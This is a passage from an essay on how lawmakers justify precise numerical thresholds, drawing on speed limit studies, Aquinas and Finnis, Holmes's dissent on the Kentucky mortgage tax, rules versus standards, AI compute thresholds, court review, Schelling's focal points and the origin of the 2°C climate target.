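The journal that published Lave's article printed three comments on it in 1989, and all three found that average speed mattered as well as the spread of speeds. David Levy and Peter Asch used state data from 1985 and added factors such as income, alcohol and driver age. They found that average speed and spread each increased the other's effect on death rates. Spread significantly raised death rates only once average speed reached 63.8 mph, well above the sample average of 55.2 mph. Richard Fowles and Peter Loeb found both average speed and spread significant in data from 1979.

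Snyder (1989), in *Speeding, Coordination, and the 55-MPH Limit*, measured the spread above and below the median speed separately, using data from 26 states for 1972 to 1974. A wider gap between the median and the fast drivers was associated with more deaths, but a wider gap on the slow side was not. This fits poorly with the comparison to driving sides, because when a rule works by getting people to match, departing from it in either direction should do harm. If only the fast drivers add to the deaths, the limit is useful mainly as an upper bound.

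Lave replied that his critics had mixed data from different types of road. Fowles and Loeb, for example, had used speeds on interstates to explain deaths on every road in a state. When he re-ran their models with what he considered better groupings, he got results similar to his own. McCarthy judges that the spread of speeds clearly matters and that higher speeds make crashes more severe, but that the effect of average speed on the number of crashes is less certain.

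The Transportation Research Board describes later research in Adelaide that avoided mixing data from different roads by comparing cars in injury crashes with other cars passing the same place at the same time of day. Above the limit of 60 km/h, the risk of such a crash roughly doubled with every additional 5 km/h. Drivers below the limit had no significantly higher risk. However, traffic there averaged about the limit, so drivers who exceeded it were also departing from the speed of the others. The study doesn't show how much of the extra risk came from speed itself and how much came from the difference in speed.

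### What happened when limits rose

A legislature can't directly set the average speed or the spread of speeds, so it is more useful for it to know the effect of the limit itself. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 states did so. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, estimated that the higher limit reduced deaths per mile across those states by 3.4% to 5.1%.

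Lave and Elias reasoned that a speed limit on one road affects the others. Because the federal government had threatened to cut highway funds to states that didn't enforce the 55 mph limit, police spent 29% of their patrol hours on rural interstates, which had only 9% of the deaths. A higher limit could free officers to catch drunk drivers elsewhere and draw fast drivers from dangerous side roads to safer interstates. So they counted deaths on all roads in a state. Between 1986 and 1988, the fatality rate fell by 6.15% in the states that raised the limit and by 2.62% in the states that didn't.

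The states that kept 55 mph were a poor comparison group because, apart from Alaska and Hawaii, they were all in the Northeast or the mid-Atlantic region. Lave and Elias therefore also used a model that other researchers had applied to deaths on rural interstates, which had shown increases in most states. When they replaced those deaths with all deaths in the state, the effect of the new limit disappeared. When they divided statewide deaths by miles driven, they found an average fall of 3.4%, or 5.1% when they combined the 40 states. The result depends heavily on the choice to adjust for the extra driving.

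Zador and Lund, in *Comments on "Did the 65 mph speed limit save 3,113 lives?"*, objected to an earlier version of the claim. They noted that 3,113 lives over two years was almost as many as had been lost on rural interstates in all of 1986, and that there was little evidence that police had moved to other roads. Lave and Elias later cited statements from several states and a police association that police had moved, but they had no figures.

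Congress repealed the national limit in 1995. In an article for Access, Lave reported that deaths fell by 0.7% in 1996, although opponents had predicted a rise of 10% to 14%. He added that this was no reason to keep raising limits. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) reports that deaths rose by 0.6% that year. Farmer's study has the advantage of covering 25 years, from 1993 to 2017.

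Farmer compared each state's yearly death rate with the highest limit on any of its roads, adjusting for the general trend, unemployment, young drivers and seat belts. Each 5 mph increase was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile driven on interstates and freeways and 2.8% more on other roads. He estimates that higher limits caused 36,760 deaths over the study period. His data didn't cover road improvements or safety campaigns, which may have differed between states.

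| Study | What the researchers compared | Deaths they counted, per mile travelled | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lave | Average speed and spread of speeds in different states, 1981 and 1982 | On one type of road at a time | Spread mattered on some roads, average speed on none |
| Lave and Elias | Limits of 55 and 65 mph on rural interstates, 1976 to 1990 | On all roads in the state | 3.4% to 5.1% fewer with the higher limit |
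| Farmer | Highest limit in each state, 1993 to 2017 | On interstates and freeways, and separately on other roads | 8.5% and 2.8% more for each 5 mph |

These findings conflict less than they seem. If Lave and Elias were right about 1987, part of the gain came from relaxing a federal requirement that had misdirected the police. States could gain from that only while the requirement lasted, and most of Farmer's data come from after its repeal. In those years, higher limits were associated with more deaths even on the other roads, where a shift of police and traffic should have made driving safer. Farmer's estimate is therefore the better guide for a legislature choosing a limit today.

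But Farmer's study measured speed limits and not actual speeds, so it doesn't refute Lave's claim about spread. According to the Transportation Research Board, when states raised limits by 10 mph in 1987, average speeds generally rose by about 4 mph and the spread of speeds by about 1 mph. Either change could have caused the extra deaths.

### If only the spread mattered

Suppose Lave was right that the level of speed made no difference to deaths, at least within the range he studied. The best limit would then be whichever one brought drivers' speeds closest together, and the benefit of having it would be almost entirely coordination value. Lave advised choosing a limit that people would obey. Traffic engineers often similarly set the limit near the 85th percentile speed, so that it reflects how fast people already drive.

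Even so, coordination itself can rule out some numbers. A study of roads in Virginia found that speeds varied least when the posted limit was 5 to 10 mph below the road's design speed. If a motorway had a limit of 30 mph, some drivers would obey it while others ignored it, and the resulting spread of speeds would be dangerous.

Drivers may also coordinate on a speed other than the legal limit. Shinar describes returning to Washington after a few months abroad and noticing that he was driving at nearly 70 mph on a ring road where he used to drive at 60. The posted limit was still 55. He felt as safe as before and decided to keep up with the traffic. If the point was to match the other drivers, he was right to ignore the sign, and the law had contributed little to the coordination.

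Most of the later evidence suggests that the level of speed also matters. If it does, limits of 55 and 75 mph will lead to different numbers of deaths, and coordination can justify only the choice among limits within the permissible range.

### Aquinas and Finnis on filling in the law

Thomas Aquinas gave a much older account of rules whose purpose is clear but whose details are open. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he distinguished two ways human law can derive from natural law, the moral requirements he thought people could discover by reason. Some laws are conclusions from general principles, as the rule against killing follows from the principle that we should harm nobody. Others, which he called determinations (*determinatio*), make a general principle specific. People can work out by reason that wrongdoers should be punished, for example, but lawmakers have to decide on the punishment. He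 compared lawmakers to a craftsman who has to give the general form of a house some particular shape.

Aquinas held that the details of a determination get their force from human law alone. The legal philosopher John Finnis developed this idea in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He stresses that a craftsman making a door is guided by its purpose, though every dimension could have been slightly different. Similarly, reasoning can establish that a city needs a speed limit somewhere around 50 km/h, but an authority has to pick the exact number. Finnis thinks a community can settle such questions only by unanimity or by authority, and unanimity is rarely possible.

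Finnis's account differs from an appeal to convention. Suppose a driver is alone on a city street at three in the morning and wants to drive at 53 km/h. Coordination gives her no reason to slow down to 50, because there are no other drivers to match. On Finnis's account she still has a reason, because the city needed to settle the matter and someone entitled to do so has settled it. He describes authority as solving coordination problems, but he uses "coordination problem" more broadly than game theorists do. The strength of her reason depends on the standing of whoever set the limit, and a critic could fairly call that reason weak at that hour.

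The account also puts a burden on lawmakers. They can rely on their authority only to settle questions that reason leaves open, and which questions are open can change as people learn more about the rule's effects.

### How evidence narrows the range

In a simplified example, suppose a state is choosing its motorway speed limit from the multiples of 5 mph. At a limit of 65, traffic averages 65 mph and there is one death for every 200 million miles driven. Each 5 mph added to the limit raises the average speed by 2 mph, in line with what happened in 1987. The legislature will keep raising the limit as long as each step saves at least 1.2 million hours of travel (about 137 years) per additional death.

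If raising the limit from 65 to 70 mph increases deaths by 8.5%, as Farmer estimates, then every 100 million miles of driving takes about 45,900 fewer hours and results in 0.0425 more deaths. That is 1.08 million hours saved per additional death, so the legislature should stop at 65. Raising the limit from 60 to 65 is worthwhile because it saves about 1.25 million hours per additional death.

The result is sensitive to Farmer's estimate of 8.5%. The confidence interval around that estimate, which indicates how far chance could have thrown it off, runs from 5.5% to 11.5%. The same calculation gives the following limits for different values.

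| Increase in deaths for each 5 mph | Best limit |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 80 mph |
| 8% | 65 mph |
| 8.5% | 65 mph |
| 9% | 60 mph |
| 11.5% | 55 mph |

If the legislature knows only that the effect lies between 5.5% and 11.5%, the evidence rules out limits of 50 and 85 mph but allows those from 55 to 80. If better studies narrowed the effect to between 8% and 9%, only 60 and 65 would remain. A state that had chosen 75 on the earlier evidence would have made a defensible choice, but it could no longer defend keeping that limit by saying that the evidence allows it.

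Better evidence would not reduce the range to a single number. Near the best limit, the exact number hardly matters because the time gained and the lives lost almost balance. Even if the legislature knew that the effect was exactly 8.5%, a limit of 66 instead of 65 would make the overall result worse by the equivalent of only about 460 hours per 100 million miles driven. A limit of 80 would make it worse by about 36,000 hours.

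The range can also change. If safer cars reduced the death rate by a fifth, the best limit at 8.5% would rise from 65 to 70. The committee gives similar reasons for reviewing limits periodically. It declined to recommend its own limit because roads differ too much.

Evidence about deaths can't settle how many hours of travel a life is worth. With the original death rate and an effect of 8.5%, a legislature that required 1 million hours saved per additional death would choose 70 mph, and one that required 1.5 million would choose 55. People who disagree about this don't regard 55 and 70 as equally good, so they need a procedure for settling the disagreement.

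## The argument that a line must be drawn somewhere

A legislature that has to choose between speed limits of 65 and 66 mph can defend its choice by saying that the law needs a line somewhere, so nobody can reasonably complain about exactly where it falls. This differs from the argument from coordination, because the law can need a line even when nobody has any reason to match what others do. The two are easy to confuse because, on either argument, the number could have been different.

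### Holmes and the Kentucky mortgage tax

The classic statement of the argument is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, but exempted loans that fell due within five years. The company, which had $18,805,000 of bonds to secure, paid the $37,610 tax under protest and sued, arguing that the exemption denied it the equal protection of the laws.

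Holmes began with distinctions that everyone agrees the law may make, such as those between night and day or childhood and maturity. The change is gradual, so somebody has to pick a point. Taken by itself, the point seems arbitrary, since a point slightly to either side would do nearly as well. But because a point is necessary and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it precisely, he thought courts must accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

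Holmes's argument justifies a number only where the law needs a line and reason can't settle its exact place, and only if the number falls within the permissible range. Unlike the argument from coordination, it doesn't depend on people wanting to match one another. A Kentucky borrower, for example, gained nothing if other people borrowed for the same number of years.

Holmes lost by five votes to four. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that the tax was arbitrary, because two loans could be identical except that one ran for 59 months and the other for 60, and only the second would owe anything. He accepted that Kentucky could charge less for recording a shorter loan, which needed protection for less time, but not that it could charge the full tax on one loan and nothing on the other.

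The company's bonds ran for thirty years. It would have owed the tax even if the line had been at six years or twenty, so it wasn't objecting to the line's exact position. Holmes's argument is a good reply to someone with a 61-month loan who wants the line at 62 months, but not to someone who thinks the state didn't need a line because the tax could have risen with the length of the loan.

Holmes answered that objection differently. He thought a state could reasonably tax only long loans because they were typically large transactions in the money market, while short ones were often small loans to needy people who had mortgaged their houses. The length of the loan was a proxy for the kind of borrower. Whether it was a good proxy depended on how people in Kentucky borrowed, and Holmes admitted that he might have doubts about it. A critic who thinks training compute is a poor proxy for danger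 is making a similar complaint, which can't be answered by pointing out that every law needs a line somewhere.

Justice Louis Brandeis also dissented, at greater length than Holmes, and listed many numerical lines that the Court had already upheld (U.S. Supreme Court, 1928). A fire inspection law covered hotels with 50 rooms but not those with 49, a mine inspection law applied to mines with six or more employees, and one state banned herding sheep within two miles of a house. If a one-month difference made the Kentucky tax unlawful, it is hard to see how any of these laws could have survived.

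### What one person gains from a sharp line

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when officials work out what the law requires. They work out a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 mph, in advance, but they work out much of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, only when a case comes up. A rule takes more work to make because somebody has to study the question first, but it takes less work to apply, both for officials and for people who want to know whether they are complying.

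A compute threshold is a rule in Kaplow's sense. Its precision lets developers know their duties in advance, makes decisions easier, limits officials' discretion and helps them treat everyone equally. We can test whether these benefits are forms of coordination value by imagining that only one developer in the world is subject to the threshold. Any coordination value would then disappear, just as a rule about which side of the road to drive on would be useless to the only driver in a country.

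The lone developer would still have notice, since it could work out before training whether its model would cross 10^25 FLOP and, if so, budget for the required tests. The value of that notice depends on how accurately the developer can estimate its compute. If its estimates can be wrong by 10%, it can't be sure of its duties when it plans a model close to the threshold, however precisely the law defines it.

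Decisions would also still be cheap, since counting operations is easier than assessing how dangerous a model is. But a precise rule saves money overall only if it applies to enough cases to recover the extra cost of writing it. To use invented figures, suppose a government could spend €10 million working out a numerical threshold or €1 million writing a vague standard. Deciding whether a model is covered then costs €50,000 under the threshold and €1 million under the standard. The threshold is cheaper overall only if at least ten models need a decision.

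The effort saved by making decisions easier therefore depends on how many cases there are, not on whether the parties match one another. This saving is smaller for AI models than for cars. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the number of models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 at around 20, whereas a speed limit applies to millions of drivers. A government could perhaps study 20 models individually. But a threshold also lets the developers of a much larger number of small models see, with almost no effort, that they have no such duties.

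The threshold would also still limit officials' discretion. An official who disliked the developer couldn't decide that a model at half the threshold was large enough to regulate. If anything, a developer with no competitors would need this protection more, because it couldn't point to a rival that the official had treated better.

Equal treatment is harder to classify because it requires someone to compare with. With a single developer, it can only mean that officials treat this year's model as they treated last year's. If there are two developers and the regulator wrongly exempts one, that is unfair to the other, but it isn't a coordination failure, because the other still learns as much from testing its model as before. By contrast, a driver who keeps left after everyone else has moved to the right is in danger.

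Suppose the regulator gave every developer its own exact threshold, 10^25 for one and 3 × 10^25 for another. Each developer would still know its duties in advance, and officials could still decide cases with little effort or discretion. The developers would lose equal treatment and any coordination value of a shared threshold. Most of the benefits of a sharp line therefore come from its precision and don't require a common number.

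These benefits are good reasons to prefer a number to a vague standard, but they can't show that 10^25 is better than 10^26, which is just as precise. The argument from coordination has the same weakness, but the argument from clarity doesn't depend on showing that anybody needs to match anybody else. If a regulator in Brussels defends 10^25 because it is clear, her defence is just as good when California uses another number.

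### Near-identical cases

Brandeis also described an Illinois inheritance tax that the Supreme Court had upheld. Someone who inherited $10,000 paid 3% and kept $9,700. Someone who inherited $10,001 paid 4% on the whole amount and kept $9,600.96, so the extra dollar left the heir $99.04 worse off. Anyone who inherited between $10,001 and about $10,104 would have kept more by inheriting exactly $10,000.

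A compute threshold can have a similar effect. In a hypothetical example, training costs €100 million per 10^25 FLOP, and the duties that begin above the threshold cost €5 million per model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost of training | €99 million | €101 million |
| Cost of duties | None | €5 million |
| Total | €99 million | €106 million |

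Model B took 2% more compute than Model A, but it costs its developer 7% more. The public may lose too, because Model A is exempt from the tests required for Model B. If those tests are worth doing on Model B, they are probably worth doing on Model A, which is likely to be about as capable.

Moving the threshold to 1.2 × 10^25 would solve the problem for these two models and create it for models at 1.19 × 10^25 and 1.21 × 10^25. Holmes was right that a sharp line always leaves pairs like this, so their existence is not an objection to any particular number. But lawmakers also choose how much a developer's duties increase at the line. If the duties cost €50 million instead of €5 million, Model B's developer would have a much more serious complaint, and saying that the line had to go somewhere would not answer it.

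The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if it doesn't (*Smooth and Bumpy Laws*, 2014). Many legally relevant facts, such as how much harm somebody has done, vary by degree, and Kolber thinks that lawmakers who attach bumpy consequences to them owe a justification. The European threshold is bumpy in two ways. A set of duties applies all at once when a model crosses 10^25, and the threshold adds no more duties after that, even if the model is a hundred times larger.

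### Stopping just short of the line

A developer that knows exactly where the threshold is can also plan to stay below it. Let x\* be the amount of compute a developer would use if there were no threshold, and x the amount it actually uses, both in units of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that departing from its preferred amount costs the developer €500(x − x\*)² million in lost value, and that the duties again cost €5 million. Stopping at the threshold (x = 1) saves the €5 million but costs €500(x\* − 1)² million, so it is worthwhile as long as x\* is less than 1.1.

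So every developer that would have preferred to use between 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP stops at 10^25 instead. If the duties cost €20 million, the range would extend to 1.2 × 10^25. But a developer that wants ten times as much compute as the threshold won't give up nine-tenths of it to save a few million euros. The incentive to stop short is strongest for companies that would otherwise end up slightly above the threshold.

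In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, worry that developers might train models only up to the threshold, leaving them more biased and error-prone than they would be with further training. They give no example of a company that has done this. They also think compute thresholds could push developers towards more efficient kinds of model. Governments may have good reasons to want that, such as saving energy, but the lawyers think governments should pursue those aims openly and not as a side effect of safety law.

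A threshold's effect depends on what a developer gives up to stay below it. If the developer settles for a less capable model, the law has at least reduced what it uses compute to estimate. If the developer keeps the same capabilities while using less of the compute that counts toward the threshold, it avoids the duties and the danger remains. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that existing compute thresholds leave room for this second kind of avoidance, and recommend changes to how regulators count compute. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the European threshold encourages companies to get under it without necessarily making their models less dangerous.

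A driver gains nothing by evading the rule about which side of the road to use, because she wants to match other drivers. But a developer who stops at 0.99 × 10^25 has complied with the law and may still have defeated its purpose.

### Graduated duties

Kentucky was one of several states that taxed the recording of mortgages. Brandeis noted that Alabama and New York, the first to do so, charged the same rate whatever the length of the loan, and that critics found this unfair to short-term borrowers. Other states looked for a compromise. The table applies the laws he described to two imaginary loans, each as large as the one in the Kentucky case.

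| Law | Tax per $100 | Tax on a 59-month loan | Tax on a 61-month loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 1917 | Nothing for loans under five years, otherwise 20 cents | $0 | $37,610 |
| Minnesota, 1913 | 15 cents, or 25 cents for loans over five years | $28,208 | $47,013 |
| Oklahoma, 1913 | 2 cents for loans under two years, rising in steps to 10 cents at five years | $15,044 | $18,805 |
| South Dakota, 1919 | 10 cents for each year or part of a year, up to 50 cents | $94,025 | $94,025 |

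Oklahoma's tax rose by only a tenth as much as Kentucky's between 59 and 61 months. South Dakota's didn't rise at all over that range, although it jumped at other points, such as by $18,805 between 48 and 49 months. All four laws were equally precise, because a clerk could calculate the tax from the loan's amount and due date. Borrowers therefore had notice, and officials had little discretion. So a law can have the benefits of precision without a large jump at any one point.

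The same is true of the invented compute example. Suppose the cost of the duties rose evenly from nothing at 10^25 FLOP to €5 million at 2 × 10^25. A developer could save €50,000 by cutting its compute by 0.01 × 10^25, but it would lose as much in value. It would do best to cut half that amount. Only developers that wanted to exceed the threshold by 0.5% or less would stop at the line, compared with 10% or less when the whole cost began at once.

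Lawmakers can't always increase a duty gradually with model size. A tax can rise by a cent at a time, but a developer either reports an incident to the regulator or doesn't. Testing is easier to adjust, because a regulator can require more or longer tests for larger models. Where a duty can't vary in size, lawmakers can still set a lower threshold for lighter duties and a higher one for heavier duties.

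Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe an American rule on investment in Chinese companies that sets three compute thresholds. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They may not make certain deals if the system took more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each threshold matters less than a single one would, but the Treasury must defend three numbers instead of one.

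So a critic of a threshold can argue that the duties should have grown more gradually, without showing that a nearby number would be better. Holmes's argument doesn't rule this out, because it starts from cases in which a line is necessary. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They also advise policymakers to state their goals clearly before designing one, which would help them see whether they need one large step or several small ones.

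### Case-by-case standards

Lawmakers could also set no compute threshold and require testing for any model that might cause serious harm. Developers couldn't escape that duty by training a model with 0.99 × 10^25 operations, but they would have to guess how a regulator would judge a model they hadn't built yet. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn doubt that compute is the right measure, but they still want a bright line because they think a qualitative standard with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

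In *The Value of Vagueness*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that making a law more precise can make it more arbitrary. A law against leaving a child under 12 at home alone for more than two hours forbids parents to leave a sensible eleven-year-old for an afternoon, but allows them to leave a frightened twelve-year-old all night. A law against neglect fits the real concern more closely, but parents can't be sure what it requires, and an official who dislikes a family can more easily use it against them.

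Whether a number or a standard is less arbitrary therefore depends on how closely the number tracks the law's purpose and how far people can trust the officials who would otherwise decide. A compute threshold becomes harder to defend on this ground as the link between compute and danger weakens. It is easier to defend if regulators lack the expertise to judge models individually, or if companies have a lot of influence over regulators.

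The EU combines a number with a standard, since crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption. The developer of Model B could try to rebut it, and the Commission could bring in Model A on other evidence. This reduces the unfairness between near-identical cases and makes stopping just short of the threshold a less reliable way to avoid duties. But it brings back some of the uncertainty and expense the threshold was supposed to remove.

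### How American courts review numbers

People affected by a regulatory threshold can sometimes ask a court to strike it down. The court must then decide whether the threshold is too arbitrary to be lawful, and American courts require more justification from agencies than from legislatures.

The D.C. Circuit's *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001) concerned percentages that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had chosen. The FCC controlled the prices that dominant local telephone companies charged long-distance companies for access to their networks. In 1999 it decided to relax these controls in metropolitan areas where the local company faced enough competition. It measured competition by collocation, meaning that rivals had installed equipment in the local company's buildings.

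For one type of service, a local company qualified for the first stage of relief if rivals had equipment in 15% of its buildings in the area, or in buildings that brought in 30% of its revenue from the service. The second stage required 50% of buildings or 65% of revenue. The FCC set higher thresholds for another type of service, where it saw a greater risk of abuse. The long-distance companies objected that collocation was a poor measure of competition and that the FCC had chosen its percentages arbitrarily.

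The court upheld both the measure and the percentages. It accepted that collocation was imperfect, but the FCC had found it better than the alternatives the companies had suggested, and a full study of every market would have been slow and burdensome. On the percentages, the court repeated an earlier ruling that an agency "may not pluck a number out of thin air". The FCC had to explain how its numbers related to the problem it was regulating, and they had to fall within a "zone of reasonableness", but they didn't have to be the best possible numbers.

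The FCC had some evidence for its numbers. In local markets, for example, it found that collocation in about 18% of a company's buildings coincided with more than 2,000 miles of competitors' fibre-optic cable. This suggests that rivals had invested substantially at roughly that level of collocation, though it doesn't show that 15% is a better threshold than 14% or 16%. The zone of reasonableness is similar to a permissible range, but a court asks only whether an agency could reasonably think that the number falls within it.

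Legislatures have an easier time defending the lines they draw. In a 1993 case quoted in *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), the Supreme Court said that anyone who challenges an ordinary legislative classification as irrational must rule out every conceivable basis for it. The legislature doesn't have to state its reasons. Twenty years earlier, in an Illinois tax case reproduced by FindLaw, the Court gave states wide latitude to draw the lines they thought would produce a reasonable tax system. Holmes's approach now looks closer to American law than the majority opinion he dissented from.

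Under this test, a court would probably uphold California's figure of 10^26 even if the legislature had never explained it. That wouldn't show that the number was a good one, because a judge can think a line foolish and still conclude that elected legislators were entitled to draw it.

### European review of thresholds

European judges also examine whether a law treats comparable cases equally and whether it is proportionate, meaning that it burdens people no more than its aim requires. The EU's Court of Justice had an opportunity to apply both principles to a 2009 directive on the fees that airports charge airlines. The Commission first proposed covering airports with more than a million passengers a year or more than 25,000 tons of cargo, according to the European Parliament's *Airport charges* (2008). The directive instead covered airports with over five million passengers and the busiest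 airport in each member state, as Mengozzi explained to the Court in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mengozzi delivered on 16 December 2010* (2010).

Luxembourg complained that the EU directive on airport charges covered its airport but exempted airports with similar traffic in other countries. It asked the European Court of Justice to annul the provision about the busiest airports, citing equal treatment, proportionality and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't do the job well enough themselves. The Court rejected the challenge in 2011. According to the Court's *The Court confirms the validity of the directive on airport charges* (2011), the airport came within the directive because it had the most passengers in Luxembourg and a privileged position as the point of entry into the country.

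The directive was meant to create a common framework for airport charges, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Luxembourg v Parliament and Council* (2011). The Court justified covering Luxembourg's airport on the ground that airlines flying to Luxembourg had a special need to use it. If the need for a common rule had been enough by itself, the Court could have told Luxembourg that every country had to follow the same one.

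A more recent case concerned the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. That is 10% of the EU's population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025). In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon argued before the General Court that the rule violated equal treatment and its freedom to conduct a business, among other rights. The court dismissed the action, and Amazon said it intended to appeal. A tenth was chosen partly because it is round, but the number of users at least indicates how many people a platform could harm, whether or not any other regulator uses the same figure.

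### Would "we needed a common number" be enough?

The FCC said that it had relied on its expertise, the evidence before it and its wish for "a bright-line rule to guide the industry". The court didn't have to decide whether the wish for a bright-line rule would have been enough alone, but it said that an agency can't avoid review just by calling its thresholds policy determinations. If the FCC had said only that the industry needed one number, that justification would probably have failed, because it would have explained why the FCC chose a percentage but not why it chose 15% instead of 5% or 90%.

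The argument that a line must be drawn somewhere would be a good answer to someone who preferred 16% to 15%. Once an agency has shown that anything from 12% to 20% would serve its purpose, it can pick 15% because that number is easy to remember, and a court that follows the D.C. Circuit has no reason to object. The need for a common number can justify the choice within the zone of reasonableness, but not the boundaries of the zone.

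The exception is a rule whose purpose is to get people to do the same thing. If an agency had to decide which side of a new road drivers should use, "everyone needs to use the same side" would be a complete explanation, because the rule would be meant to prevent collisions between drivers using different sides.

The European compute threshold is meant to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so a regulator defending 10^25 in court would need to connect the number to those risks. She could add that developers benefit from having one number in every jurisdiction. But if that were her only reason, she would have to show that differences between jurisdictions' thresholds cause some harm of their own, and that this harm matters more than how many dangerous models each threshold would catch.

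## Whether a shared number can restrain parties who gain by breaking it

A common threshold would be worth much more if it also restrained people who would rather ignore it. Drivers don't need to be restrained to keep to the usual side of the road, because they would crash if they didn't. But an army may gain by using a weapon that both sides have so far avoided, and a country may gain by leaving emissions cuts to others. Armies have still respected some limits in war, and governments have agreed on a limit to global warming. Writers have used Schelling's idea of a focal point to explain both.

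### Limits in war

Schelling discussed the Korean War in *Arms and Influence*, a later book excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The United States did not use nuclear weapons and did not bomb targets across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Its enemies did not bomb the vital area around Pusan in South Korea or attack American bases in Japan. The two sides mostly had to infer these limits from each other's actions, so the limits had to be simple enough for both to recognise.

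Schelling makes the same point about poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use. They could have adopted other limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. He thought some of these might have been more sensible. But each raises questions that enemies can't easily settle during a war, while "no gas" raises hardly any. Similarly, a government that thought ten nuclear weapons acceptable would have to explain why eleven were not.

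A more detailed limit is easier to get around. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles.

Schelling had earlier argued that some lines also hold better than others because people who are giving ground need a recognisable place to stop. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but if she accepts 49%, the other side will expect her to keep retreating. Similarly, an army can make a stand at a river. There may be no strong reason to stop at such a point, but anyone who wants to go further has to answer "If not here, where?"

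None of this removes the temptation to break the limit. Suppose an attacker would gain 5 from a surprise gas attack and lose 8 if the enemy retaliated. If retaliation is certain, the attack isn't worth making. Under a rule that allows gas in defence, however, the attacker might persuade the enemy that it was only defending itself. If the chance of retaliation falls to one in two, the expected loss is only 4, so the attack is worth making. A clear line makes a breach easier to recognise, but the fear of retaliation is what restrains the attacker. Schelling likewise doubted that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, explained by itself why nobody used gas, since each side could choose whether to keep to it and knew that the other would respond in kind.

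Schelling's best examples are all-or-none lines, whereas a compute threshold separates models that differ only in degree. But he allows that people can also use lines with no physical meaning, such as a line of latitude, which can work because it is on everybody's map. A number published in a law could stand out for the same reason. Lawmakers also have time to negotiate and write down details, so they depend less than armies do on finding a line that everyone would have guessed.

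### Coordination among those who punish

In these wars, each side could punish the other by itself. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast considered a harder case, in which a ruler can survive opposition from any one group of citizens but not from all the groups together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler seizes property worth 3 from each of two groups. Resisting costs a group 1, and the ruler returns the property only if both resist. If both resist, each loses 1. If neither does, each loses 3, and a group that resists alone loses 4. So each should resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. This is an assurance game, like the stag hunt.

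A clever ruler would take property from only one group. The other group would then lose 1 by helping it resist and nothing by staying out, so it has no immediate reason to help. It may still help if it expects to need help itself. Suppose the ruler will seize 3 from one group, picked at random, every year in which he expects no joint resistance. Each group then loses 1.5 a year on average. Paying 1 now to preserve the alliance is worthwhile as long as each year matters to the group at least 40% as much as the year before.

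The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. If one would resist any tax above 10% and the other would resist only above 15%, the ruler can safely charge 14%. If a constitution set the limit at 12%, both groups would know when to resist, and each could expect the other to join in. A limit of 11% or 13% would have worked as well, so here the need for a shared number can justify an arbitrary one.

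But in Weingast's model, the citizens do the coordinating. The ruler would still like to charge 14%, but he stops at 12% because he expects to lose power if he goes further. Schelling saw something similar in criminal gangs, where people obey an old leader because they expect others to help punish anyone who doesn't.

People can use a number to organise punishment only if they are willing to punish those who exceed it by a little, which narrows the range of useful numbers. If a constitution limited taxes to 2%, citizens might not think a tax of 3% worth a rebellion, and the ruler could ignore the limit.

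### How 2°C became a climate target

According to *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010), the economist William Nordhaus was the first to suggest 2°C as a critical limit for climate policy, in the 1970s. He thought it reasonable to keep the climate within its normal long-term range, and wrote that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take it beyond anything in the last several hundred thousand years. He gave no data or references for this, and described his way of setting standards as deeply unsatisfactory. In 2010 he told one of the Jaegers that he had forgotten making the suggestion.

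The number reappeared in 1990, when an international advisory group on greenhouse gases called 2°C an upper limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. Germany's advisory council on global change reached the same figure in 1995 by a different method. It estimated that average global temperatures had stayed between 10.4 and 16.1°C for roughly the last 800,000 years and allowed a margin of 0.5°C at either end, which put the upper limit at 16.6°C. The temperature at the time was about 15.3°C, 1.3°C below that limit, and the world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since before industrialisation, so the limit on total warming came to 2°C. A margin of 0.3°C would have been no less reasonable and would have given 1.8°C.

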